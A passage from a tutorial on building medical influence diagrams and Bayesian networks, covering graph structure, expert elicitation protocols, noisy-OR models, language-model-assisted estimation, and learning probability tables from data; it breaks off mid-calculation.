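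Someone who only wants to know what to do can follow Dawid and require only that the diagram represent the effects of the decisions correctly. Making every arrow causal is worth the extra work if the same graph may later have to cover options nobody has thought of yet.

### Simplifying the graph

The first draft usually has too many nodes. Shachter calls a node barren if it has no children and nobody observes it or needs its value. Removing it changes nothing, and its parents may then become barren too, so the builder can repeat this until none are left. For example, the builder can remove a node for whether the patient's cancer causes a cough if the doctor never asks about coughing and it doesn't affect the utility.

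Information arrows can also be redundant. In the lung case, the biopsy result already shows whether there was a biopsy, so the arrow from the biopsy decision to the treatment decision adds no information. An extension of Bayes-Ball finds redundant arrows automatically, and removing them can make the tables for later decisions much smaller.

Unobserved variables in the middle of the graph are sometimes worth keeping. The early version of the Great Ormond Street network had one disease node with an arrow to each finding, which assumes that the findings are unrelated once the disease is known. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that its results were disappointing. The later version, CHILD, added nodes for what goes on in the body, such as how much the blood mixes in the heart, and these explain why several findings tend to occur together.

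Another person's choice should be a chance node, because the decision maker doesn't control it. Shachter's example is a health service deciding whether to offer a screening test to patients who will choose their own treatment. The lung model assumes that patients accept what the doctor recommends. If many of them refuse surgery, the diagram needs a chance node for whether the patient agrees.

If the doctor skips the biopsy, the state "no result" has a probability of 1 whether or not the patient has cancer. If skipped tests were recorded as negative instead, the model would count them as evidence against cancer.

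### When the order of decisions is not fixed

The "no result" state works but is clumsy. In MEDIASTINET, the table for the treatment decision has 15,552 columns, and most of them describe situations that can't happen. *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) calls this a functional asymmetry, where a variable's possible results or options depend on what happened earlier. It also describes order asymmetries, where the decisions have no single fixed order.

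An ordinary influence diagram needs the order of the tests to be fixed in advance. Luque and colleagues had to do this, and they acknowledge that the best strategy might be different if the choice of the next test were part of the model. Five tests can be done in 120 different orders. The simplified case avoids this problem because its only test has to come before the treatment.

One workaround is to replace the separate decisions with general ones, such as "Which test first?" and "Which test second?", each followed by a node for its result. This keeps the ordinary diagram but makes the tables much larger. The alternative is to use another kind of diagram, such as the unconstrained influence diagram, which Jensen and Vomlelová introduced in 2002. It leaves some decisions unordered, and its solution gives the next decision to take as well as the option to pick. *Representing and Solving Asymmetric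 Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013) proposes an asymmetric influence diagram, in which earlier choices and observations can change both the later options and their order. Luque and colleagues suggest rebuilding MEDIASTINET as a decision analysis network, which also allows a partial order of decisions.

Getting the data will probably be the main difficulty. If any test can follow any other, the model needs the accuracy of each test after every possible set of earlier results, and few studies report that. If doctors disagree about which test to do first, a builder who fixes the order should at least try one or two other orders by hand.

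### Getting the graph from experts

The graph for MEDIASTINET came from several interviews with one pneumologist, who is also an author of the paper and was the only expert to evaluate the results. Building the graph this way was quick, and the causal relations were well known. But any mistaken belief the pneumologist had about how the tests relate would also have affected the evaluation.

Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, used a larger group in Australia. Four members drafted a graph, partly from early data on children who had come to the emergency department. Nine more specialists, including emergency doctors, microbiologists and a kidney specialist, then confirmed, corrected or extended it in workshops. The core team wrote out every arrow as a sentence and asked for comments in writing and in one-to-one meetings. They decided against a full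 Delphi protocol, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see the group's replies between rounds, because most of the arrows were uncontroversial.

They then produced two graphs. The first showed how the experts understood the illness, and the second was a simpler working version that merged, removed or split variables to fit the data and the purpose. Some arrows in the working version are non-causal approximations. Keeping both graphs is a good idea because readers can see where the team departed from what the experts believe.

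*Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (Hill, Joyner and colleagues, 2023) used a more formal method to model the dangerous causes of back pain. Clinicians scored the strength of the relationship between each pair of variables from 0 to 3, first alone and then after discussion. The team drew an arrow between two variables if the median score was high and the scores were close together. They recruited 16 clinicians, but half of them missed the deadline for the online task. Eight came to the first workshop and seven to the second, so the final graph represents the agreement of very few people. Five spinal experts who had not taken part reviewed it and found it acceptable, apart from problems with the node for fractures.

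Grids are easy to fill in, but each score covers only two variables, which can be strongly related only because of a third. An expert might give a high score to the CT scan and the treatment outcome, even though they are related only because both depend on the cancer. The spinal team reduced this risk by first sorting the variables into risk factors, conditions and symptoms. Without such layers, the modeller should follow the grid with the question about conditional independence.

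A very large graph may be too much for an expert to draw at once. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes from over 100 findings. Heckerman and the expert first tried to draw the dependencies among the findings directly, but failed. They then compared similar diseases two at a time, and for each pair drew a small graph of only the findings that help tell them apart. They joined these into the full graph, which took about 40 hours altogether to build. Heckerman compared the new system with an earlier version that treated all findings as independent given the disease, and judged the gain in diagnostic accuracy well worth the extra work.

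Neither the urinary nor the spinal team tested whether its procedure gives better graphs than another would. That requires an experiment in which different groups model the same problem in different ways. *BARD* (2020) presents a protocol from CREATE, a research programme set up to run such experiments on methods for analysing evidence. Small groups follow a procedure based on Delphi to build a causal network in steps, using software that helps them review each other's work and reach a consensus. To find out whether the network itself helps, an experiment has to give the comparison groups the same time and chance to talk. Otherwise any benefit might come from having several people work on the problem.

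### Learning the graph from data

If there are enough past cases, an algorithm can propose arrows. Some algorithms test which variables are independent given others, and some search for the graph that best fits the data, with a penalty for extra arrows. Rocchi, Scutari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Federated causal discovery in medicine* that these methods usually can't identify the true causal graph, because several graphs may fit the data equally well, as the two fuel gauge graphs would. They add that unmeasured common causes, biased selection of patients and measurement errors can lead to wrong arrows.

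Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, used an algorithm to learn a graph from 400 records about sleep and health. The graph had arrows from occupation to age and gender, even though changing jobs does not change a person's age. The variables are related, but the data alone did not show which way the arrows should go.

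The builder can prevent some of these errors by telling the algorithm which arrows are impossible, such as any arrow that runs backwards in time. Past records don't show which options the decision maker will have or what they will know when choosing, so people still have to add the decisions and the information arrows.

### Asking a language model for the graph

A language model can draw a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, without any cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's o3 to do this for networks whose correct graphs are known. They counted how many arrows someone would have to add, remove or turn round to correct each answer, ignoring direction where no data could settle it. They also tried a standard algorithm, hill climbing, on 100 cases, and a combined method in which a language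 model used scores from those 100 cases to improve its first graph. The table gives the average number of errors on six well-known networks, along with the number of arrows in the correct graph. (Child is the Great Ormond Street network.)

| Network | Arrows in correct graph | Language model alone | Algorithm with 100 cases | Model and 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
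| Asia | 8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Child | 25 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 40.2 |
| Alarm | 46 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |

The second column shows how many errors an empty diagram would make, since every arrow would be missing. The algorithm made fewer errors than an empty diagram only on Child. The language model did well on the two tiny networks and made fewer errors than an empty diagram on the next three, but it made more on Hailfinder, a large weather network. More data helped on most networks. With 250 cases, the combined method's errors fell to 12.6 on Child and 32.4 on Insurance.

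The model's training data may have included these networks, because they are in many textbooks and software packages. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model wasn't relying on memory, because its errors on the larger networks mostly increased when it had only the names of the variables. But it still drew the Asia network perfectly from the names, as one would expect if it had memorised a famous example. Three recently published networks are a fairer test, and the results were mixed. The language model alone made about half as many errors as the algorithm on one (15.6 against 30.8), but more on the other two (15.2 against 13.2, and 45.0 against 32.6).

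The choice of model made a big difference, but not a predictable one. On Alarm, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14.2 errors, the older GPT-4o made 32.0, and o3-pro, which is stronger on most tests, made 44.8. Far better models have appeared since, so these counts are probably out of date, but the best general model still may not draw the best graph.

Asking a second model to check the first is easy, but it may not catch many mistakes. Shaposhnyk and colleagues did this on the sleep data with GPT-4o and Claude, and the second model confirmed 10 of the 12 arrows the first had proposed. Two models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. The models also suggested that stress and sleep affect each other, and the researchers had to pick one direction because the graph can't contain a loop. The models may have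 been more useful for listing possible common causes missing from the data, such as depression and income.

A language model is therefore best used to suggest arrows and variables that the experts can accept or reject. As with lists of objectives, the experts should make their own version first. Counting errors also gives every arrow the same weight, even though a missing arrow from a treatment to a serious complication could reverse the diagram's advice and a wrong arrow between two symptoms may not change it.

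### Common faults and their signs

Many mistakes in a graph show up when the builder tries to fill in the tables or looks at the first results.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| An information arrow from something the decision maker won't know yet | The expected utility is too good to be true, and tests seem worthless |
| An information arrow from something the decision itself affects | The arrows form a loop, and the software rejects the graph |
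| No path from a decision to the utility | Every option has the same expected utility |
| No information arrow from a test result to the treatment decision | The model never recommends the test if it costs anything |
| Arrows drawn as steps in a flow chart | Experts can't say what the probabilities in a table mean, or all its rows are the same |
| Arrows from effects to causes | Experts struggle to give the numbers, and extra arrows appear between the causes |
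| Skipped tests recorded as negative | The probability of disease falls when the doctor does nothing |
| Another person's choice drawn as a decision | The model assumes that the other person always does what suits the decision maker |
| No arrow between tests that fail for the same reason | A few results push the probability of disease close to 0 or 1 |

The last of these faults is easy to overlook because the results look precise. After a positive CT, one biopsy misses 22% of the cancers. If a model allowed the doctor to repeat the biopsy and treated the two results as independent given whether the patient has cancer, it would calculate that both biopsies miss only 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, of the cancers. But if the needle missed the first time because the affected lymph node was out of reach, it will probably miss again. The second biopsy would then add much less information than the model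 assumes, and some patients would have surgery based on its result. To correct this, the builder can draw an arrow from the first result to the second, or add a node for whether the needle can reach the cancer, with arrows to both results.

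## Getting probabilities from experts

With the graph finished, the builder has to fill in a probability table for every chance node. The simplified lung case needs only three probabilities: how likely a patient with a positive CT scan is to have cancer in the middle lymph nodes, how likely the biopsy is to be positive if the cancer is there, and how likely it is to be positive if it isn't. Many diagrams need far more. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, describe an influence diagram for treating cancer of the oesophagus that needed almost 3,000. They collected patient records and searched the literature, but the disease is rare in the Netherlands and hardly any published results fitted the diagram, so they had to rely on the knowledge of two cancer specialists.

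### How people misjudge probabilities

People tend to use mental shortcuts when they estimate probabilities, and Bielza and colleagues describe three that bias the estimates. One is availability, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, a doctor who recently lost a patient after lung surgery may overestimate the operation's risk.

Representativeness means focusing on specific details and ignoring background information. People think the coin tosses HTHTTHTH are more likely than HTHTHTHT, but each sequence has a probability of 1 in 256. Similarly, a doctor may notice that a patient looks like a typical case of advanced cancer and forget how common advanced cancer is among such patients. An influence diagram gives some protection because it has separate tables for how common the cancer is and how accurate the biopsy is, and the software combines them.

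Anchoring means starting from an initial number and adjusting it too little. If an interviewer asks whether the biopsy finds more or less than 90% of cancers, the expert's estimate will probably be closer to 90% as a result. Interviewers should therefore avoid suggesting numbers. Technical skill and experience don't remove any of these biases.

### The SRI interview

Interview protocols try to limit the biases. The most influential is the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) protocol, which has five phases.

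1. **Motivation.** The interviewer builds some rapport with the expert and explains what the numbers are for. They also consider whether the expert has a reason to shade the answers, as a doctor who performs the biopsies might.
2. **Structuring.** They define the quantity so that it passes the clarity test. "How good is the biopsy?" becomes "What is the probability of a positive result in a patient who has a positive CT scan and N2 or N3 cancer?"
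3. **Conditioning.** The expert thinks about the evidence before giving a number. For the biopsy, this could mean recalling cases where the needle missed the cancer as well as cases where it found it.
4. **Encoding.** The expert gives the probabilities.
5. **Verifying.** The interviewer checks the numbers by showing the expert the resulting distribution or by offering bets. Suppose the expert says 80%, but would rather bet on a positive biopsy than on drawing a red ball from a bag where 80 of the 100 balls are red. Then the expert really thinks the probability is higher than 80%.

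If assessing each probability takes an expert up to thirty minutes, the three in the lung case would take at most an hour and a half, while those in the oesophagus diagram could take nearly 1,500 hours.

### Faster ways to ask

Some methods don't require the expert to name a number. One uses a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector that the interviewer can resize. The expert chooses between betting on the event and betting that a spinner will land on the colour, and the interviewer adjusts the sector until the expert has no preference. The sector's share of the disc is then the expert's probability for the event.

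Van der Gaag and colleagues asked the two cancer specialists to choose between bets, but the bets often involved rare or unethical situations that were hard to imagine, and choosing took too long. The specialists also found it hard to picture a hundred patients with a particular combination of features, since they saw so few. Marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1 gave them little guidance, and they tended to space their marks to make the line look neat.

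The researchers then designed a faster method. They wrote each question out in words, such as how likely it is that a tumour of a certain shape and length has grown into the muscle of the oesophagus but no further. They printed a vertical scale beside it, marked with both numbers and words. The words were seven common Dutch expressions, which earlier studies had matched with the probabilities people attach to them. In translation, they are "certain" (100%), "probable" (85%), "expected" (75%), "fifty-fifty" (50%), "uncertain" (25%), "improbable" (15%) and "impossible" (0%). The researchers also put questions about the same situation on consecutive sheets, so that the specialists didn't have to keep switching between imaginary patients.

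The specialists answered 150 to 200 questions an hour this way. The researchers spent about ten hours preparing each two-hour interview, but each number still took only about two minutes in total. The specialists found the method comfortable and much easier than others they had used. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but not that the answers were accurate. Van der Gaag and colleagues meant it as a first pass, after which they would refine the numbers that most influenced the results.

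Words alone are riskier, because people attach different probabilities to them. The two cancer specialists used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less, because oncologists hardly ever call anything impossible. Using a language model to convert the words into probabilities may not be safe either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank such expressions in much the same order as people do but assign them probabilities that are too high. It is better to have the expert mark the scale.

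When Henrion (2013, *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*) built a 30-variable model of root disease in apple trees, a plant pathologist first described each probability with a phrase such as "a toss-up". The phrase was then replaced with a rough number, usually from a list of thirteen between 0 and 1. Henrion warns that 0 and 1 can have drastically different effects from 0.01 and 0.99. If the lung model gave healthy lymph nodes a zero chance of a positive biopsy, one positive result would prove that the patient had cancer, whatever the other evidence.

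An expert who is reluctant to give one number can give a range. This makes the interview easier but the best strategy harder to find, because different numbers within the range may favour different options. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel, 2013) describes a method that accepts whatever the expert is willing to state, such as "a positive result is more likely with cancer than without it". The method turns each statement into an equation or inequality, then calculates a second-order distribution, which shows how plausible each possible value of a probability is given the expert's statements.

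### Combining several experts

If several experts give different answers, the simplest way to combine them is to take the average. If two doctors say the biopsy finds 70% and 80% of cancers, the combined figure is 75%. The analyst can also give some experts more weight than others. The analyst can instead multiply the experts' distributions together, but then any value that one expert gives zero probability is ruled out.

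Roger Cooke's "classical method" bases the weights on performance. The experts answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert might give three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If those expected shares are p₁ to p₄ and the shares that actually occur are s₁ to s₄, the mismatch is

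I = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have at least this much mismatch by chance. With ten seed questions, the analyst finds it by calculating the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2 × 10 × I, where I measures the mismatch.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. The truth falls into Ana's four ranges 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. She was overconfident, because four of the ten true answers fell outside limits that should have contained nine. Her mismatch is 0.31 and her calibration score is 0.10. Ben's counts are 0, 5, 4 and 1, so his mismatch is 0.07 and his score is 0.68.

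The method also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The score is needed because an expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) explain in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that an expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and that experts with calibration below a cutoff get no weight. If Ana's information score is 2 and Ben's is 1, the products are 0.20 and 0.68, so Ana gets 23% of the weight and Ben 77%.

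Ten questions are probably too few to judge the experts reliably. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Good seed questions are also hard to write, because they should be close to the expert's field but have answers the expert doesn't know.

In other methods, the experts talk to each other. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator trains the experts, has them practise on a toy problem and asks about their evidence and any vested interests. Each expert then privately gives a minimum and maximum, a median and quartiles. Asking for the extremes early is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows the group all the distributions. The group discusses them and tries to agree on a single one. If the experts can't agree,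 the facilitator asks them to describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) describes the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the evidence with the others and then revises the estimate in private. The analyst combines the revised estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree and nobody has to give way to a more senior colleague.

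The evidence on which approach predicts best is mixed. Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 past studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises this comparison for measuring success with the same formula and seed questions that were used to set the weights. Williams and colleagues describe other studies less favourable to performance weights. One found that they gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weights, and another found little difference.

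Williams and colleagues compared SHELF, Cooke's method and equal weights while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. The comparison covered only one elicitation and didn't include IDEA. It seems reasonable to ask several experts and use either SHELF or equal weights, and to try performance weights only if there are plenty of good seed questions.

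### Asking for fewer numbers

Changing the structure of a large probability table can save more time than asking the expert for each probability faster. In an example from Bielza and colleagues, a patient has five stages of treatment with three options each, and the total cost has five levels from very low to very high. If all five treatments are parents of the cost, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of treatments. Each combination needs four probabilities, since the fifth follows from the other four, so the table needs 243 × 4 = 972 probabilities.

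The builder can instead add up the cost in steps, with a new node for the running total after each treatment.

- The total after two treatments needs 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 numbers.
- The totals after three, four and five treatments each depend on the previous total (five levels) and one new treatment (three options), so each needs 5 × 3 × 4 = 60.

That makes 36 + 3 × 60 = 216 numbers. Many of these must be zero because the cost is a running total and can't fall. If the cost is already medium, only medium, high and very high are possible, so the expert gives only two numbers. Over the five levels, the expert gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 numbers for each treatment option, so each of the last three tables needs 30 numbers instead of 60. The total falls to 36 + 3 × 30 = 126.

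Splitting the table is safe only if the treatments don't interact. If the third treatment were cheaper for patients who had already had the first, the running total would not be enough to predict the cost. Bielza and colleagues used such techniques in the diagram for newborn jaundice and reduced the number of probabilities by 77%.

### The noisy-OR model

Another way to save numbers is the noisy-OR model, for effects that have several possible causes. It assumes that each cause i can produce the effect by itself with probability pᵢ, and that this probability doesn't depend on which other causes are present. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

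P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where the product covers only the causes that are present. With ten possible causes, the expert gives 10 numbers instead of 1,024.

An effect can also happen for reasons that aren't in the diagram. Henrion allows for this with a base rate, p₀, which is the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. If pᵢ is now the probability of the effect when i is the only listed cause present, it already includes the base rate, so the formula has to avoid counting that more than once:

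P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) × … × (1 − pₙ)/(1 − p₀).

In the apple model, a warm autumn, late pruning or late fertilising can make a tree grow late in the season, which leaves it more vulnerable to cold. The probability of late growth is 0.1 with none of these, 0.6 with only a warm autumn, and 0.8 with only late pruning or only late fertilising. If all three are present, the probability of no late growth is 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × (0.2/0.9) × (0.2/0.9), or about 0.02, so the probability of late growth is about 0.98. The same calculation gives the rest of the table from these four numbers.

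| Causes present | Probability of late growth |
|---|---|
| Warm autumn and late pruning | 0.91 |
| Warm autumn and late fertilising | 0.91 |
| Late pruning and late fertilising | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.98 |

The pathologist had already estimated all eight probabilities directly, and Henrion found the two tables almost identical for most purposes. For a warm autumn with late pruning, for example, the pathologist had said 0.9. In a larger table, for the loss of fine roots, an extension of noisy-OR needed 5 numbers instead of 18, and its results differed from the pathologist's estimates by at most 0.15. These comparisons show that the formula can reproduce an expert's beliefs, but not that either set of numbers is right.

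In *An Empirical Study of Probability Elicitation under Noisy-OR Assumption* (2004), Zagorecki and Druzdzel had people learn about an artificial system in which noisy-OR was true, then compared their estimates with the known probabilities. Participants estimated the noisy-OR numbers more accurately than the entries of the full table. This result shows only that the noisy-OR questions are easier to answer accurately, since the assumption may be false in real problems.

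Heckerman and Shwe (2013), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, compared noisy-OR with two simpler models that used the same probabilities. One assumed that a patient has only one disease, and the other considered each disease separately, ignoring other diseases that could explain the findings. They tested the models with a medical knowledge base of 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, on 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine* in which pathologists had established the diagnosis at autopsy.

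Noisy-OR agreed best with the autopsies overall. In one case, five diseases had a probability above 50% under noisy-OR, compared with 43 under the model that considered diseases separately and none under the one-disease model. Noisy-OR was still often wrong. In three cases, it ranked the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th.

The model is unsuitable when causes interact, for example when two drugs are harmful only in combination or when one cause prevents another from working. Drury and colleagues compared several ways of simplifying a table when causes might interact. They used the anxiety table from a published network of heart disease risks, which was built from the health records of about 205,000 Spanish workers. Anxiety has four parents (depression, high blood pressure, sex and sleep duration), and the table needs 24 numbers. For each method, they found the version that came closest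 to the real table. The errors below are their total errors divided by the table's 24 rows.

| Method | Numbers needed | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all four parents into one yes-or-no node | 2 | 5.3 |
| Combine two parents into one yes-or-no node | 8 | 2.1 |
| Give each parent its own independent mechanism, as in noisy-OR | 9 | 2.3 |
| Remove the parent that matters least | 12 | 2.7 |
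| Let some parents share a mechanism | 14 | 1.5 |

Combining two parents did better than removing one and needed fewer numbers. The best combination was a node for people who have high blood pressure and sleep more than nine hours. Sharing mechanisms was the most accurate method. High blood pressure had its own mechanism, and the other three parents shared one where they could interact. The same researchers introduced this approach in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) because they consider the usual independence assumption too strong for most real systems.

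These are best-case results, since the researchers could see the correct table while choosing each simplification, whereas an expert has to guess which parents interact. Errors of two points can also be serious, because many of the true probabilities of anxiety are low. Drury and colleagues advise first removing parents with little influence, then looking for natural groups among the rest. They would try independent mechanisms before shared ones and rarely combine all the parents into a single node.

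### Asking a language model

A language model can fill in a whole table in minutes. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested this on 80 published networks in fields from healthcare to finance. They gave the models each network's graph and a description of each variable, then compared the models' probabilities with the published ones.

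Probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were all better than giving every state the same probability. When the variable names were replaced with unrelated ones, the estimates were only slightly better than random numbers, so the models were using what the variables meant. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Asking about each state separately usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution.

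Treating all states as equally likely is a low bar, though, and Nafar and colleagues say that passing it doesn't make a model safe for healthcare. They recommend treating the model's answers as initial estimates and correcting them with data. If q is the model's probability for a state, and c of n real cases are in that state, the corrected probability is

(αq + c) / (α + n),

where α is the number of real cases that the model's opinion is worth. Suppose the model says 20%, α is 10, and 3 of 5 real cases have the state. The corrected probability is (2 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 33%. In their tests, GPT-4o's estimates corrected with only 3 cases were better than estimates from 30 cases alone. The test cases came from the published networks themselves, however, and real records are often biased or incomplete. The models may also have seen some of these networks in training.

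Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, replaced the single model with a virtual survey. Their network has 8 variables and 99 parameters, and predicts whether people in India with diabetes intend to see a doctor of Ayurveda, a traditional form of medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash made up profiles of 100 people of different ages, incomes and occupations, then answered every question as each of them. For each probability, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers and averaged the rest. The survey took 8,601 calls to the model and about two hours, and cost about $6.

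Nobody has checked these probabilities against real people. The researchers compared the network with eleven predictions from psychological theory and report that it matched seven. This is weak evidence, because the model's training data probably included those theories. They also drew 100,000 simulated cases from the network and recalculated the tables from them, but this can't correct mistakes, because the cases contain only what was already in the tables. Averaging the answers of 100 invented people reduces random variation, but not the errors that all the answers share because they come from one model.

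*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of language models with cybersecurity experts who had estimated how much AI would help people to develop malware. The panels' probabilities were generally close to the experts' medians, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were not. On one probability question, the models answered 51–61% and the experts 30–39%. The models' higher answers may have been justified, because the experts had noted that the task in the question was easier than it looked on paper.

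Language models can also be inconsistent. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, asked four models how strongly each variable affects another in seven published networks, and repeated every test 25 times. Even with the temperature set to zero, which should make answers as repeatable as possible, the three larger models gave noticeably different answers from one run to the next. Adding a false arrow to the graph usually made the estimates worse, although GPT-5.4 became more accurate on one measure. The researchers advise against using language models to estimate effects for real clinical decisions. They tested estimates of effect sizes between continuous variables, which is a different task from filling in probability tables, but the inconsistency is a reason to ask every question several times.

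Better prompting may improve language models' probability estimates. Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *ANCHOR* that the models' direct estimates are often inaccurate and overconfident. They had a model list the factors that bear on a question and estimate the effect of each, then combined the estimates in a Bayesian network. The results were more reliable than direct answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave better estimates but extra reasoning didn't always help. It recommends adjusting the models' ranges using at least 15 questions with known answers, similar to the seed questions used with human experts.

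For a medical diagram, it makes sense to use a language model for rough first numbers and save the experts' time for the probabilities that could change the decision. As with objectives and arrows, the experts should give their own answers before seeing the model's, so that they don't anchor on its numbers. A large disagreement is a good reason to ask both for their evidence.

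## Getting probabilities from data and estimating the effects of actions

If there are enough past cases, the builder can fill a probability table by counting them instead of asking an expert. This gets harder when the variable depends on a decision, because the people who got each option in the past may differ from those the diagram will be used for.

### Tables from counts

Each row of a probability table needs its own count. For the umbrella diagram, the builder would count how often each forecast came before a rainy day. Suppose the records include 20 rainy days, 12 with a rainy forecast, 8 with a cloudy one and none with a sunny one. Dividing by 20 gives 60%, 40% and 0%. Henrion's warning about zeros applies here, since 20 days are too few to rule out a sunny forecast before rain.

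The usual remedy is to start with a prior, which acts like a set of imaginary cases. For a variable with two states, the prior is normally a Beta(α, β) distribution, where α and β are the imaginary counts of the two states. Its mean is α / (α + β). After h real cases of the first state and t of the second, the distribution becomes Beta(α + h, β + t). For variables with more states, the Dirichlet distribution works the same way, with one imaginary count per state. The total of the imaginary counts is the "equivalent sample size", which Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, uses to express how much weight the builder's existing knowledge gets.

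Suppose the builder believes that 10% of rainy days have a sunny forecast, 30% a cloudy one and 60% a rainy one, and trusts this belief as much as 10 days of records. The imaginary counts are then 1, 3 and 6. Adding the real counts of 0, 8 and 12 gives 1, 11 and 18 out of 30, or 3%, 37% and 60%. A sunny forecast before rain now has a small probability instead of zero. The previous section corrects a language model's estimates in the same way.

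Experts may not know how many observed cases their opinion should count as, but Heckerman describes an indirect way to find out. The expert gives a probability, then says how one imagined observation would change it. A doctor might say that the biopsy finds 78% of cancers, and that hearing of one more missed cancer would lower this estimate to 75%. If the opinion counts as n cases, then 0.78n / (n + 1) = 0.75, so n = 25.

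A single Beta distribution can't represent every belief. Heckerman's example is a thumbtack that may come from a magic shop, in which case it probably lands the same way almost every time, but nobody knows which way. A weighted mixture of Beta distributions can represent this.

Tables with many parents are harder to estimate because some combinations of the parents' states may never occur in the data. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the raw proportion for such a row is undefined (zero divided by zero), so the choice of prior matters a lot. Writing a prior for every row by hand would take too long in a big diagram. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) reviews a shortcut in which the builder gives one complete network of initial probabilities and one equivalent sample size, which is a number of imaginary cases. Each row gets a share of these cases in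 proportion to how likely its combination is. With 100 imaginary cases, a combination with a probability of 2% gets two. A few real cases can outweigh a prior that weak, so it helps to have an expert check the rarest rows.

### Missing records

Gaps in the data do little harm if, among records that otherwise match, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what the value is. Under that assumption, software can fill the gaps by expectation-maximisation. It uses a rough version of the table to calculate how likely each possible value is for each gap, counts those probabilities as fractions of cases, recalculates the table, and repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

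Medical records often break this assumption. Suppose that 100 patients with cancer in the middle lymph nodes have a biopsy, which finds 78 of the cancers. Surgeons later check the lymph nodes of half the patients with negative results and find 11 of the 22 missed cancers. The records now show 89 cancers, so the biopsy's sensitivity appears to be 78/89, or 88%. The builder can correct this by counting each checked patient twice, to represent one who wasn't checked, which gives 78%. But the correction fails if the surgeons chose to check the patients who seemed most likely to have cancer.

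A missing value can also be informative. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues studied the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. In these records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or unmeasured. The same happened with a blood test for kidney function, and the model learned that patients without a test result had a lower risk of dying, probably because doctors rarely order the test for patients who look healthy. A separate state for "not measured" would capture this, but the risk estimated for that state would no longer be accurate if the hospital began testing everyone.

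### Checking an expert's numbers against data

Data too incomplete to fill a probability table may still be good enough to check one. Lucas, de Bruijn and colleagues (2000), in *A probabilistic and decision-theoretic approach to the management of infectious disease*, built a model to help choose antibiotics for ventilated intensive-care patients who may have pneumonia. The intensive-care units they worked with in Utrecht had given up paper records six years earlier, but pneumonia in these patients always accompanies another illness, and the doctors rarely thought it worth recording. The records contained far fewer cases than the specialists expected, so the team took the probabilities from experts and the literature.

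One expert estimate was that 5% of a certain group of patients carry the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in their airways. These were patients without chronic lung disease who had been in hospital for less than five days and on a ventilator for one to two days. A laboratory database didn't record lung disease or ventilation, but it showed that 11.42% of all patients in their first five days carried the bacterium. Lucas and colleagues assumed that there were five patients without chronic lung disease for every one with it. If p is the share of carriers among patients without the disease and q the share among patients with it, then

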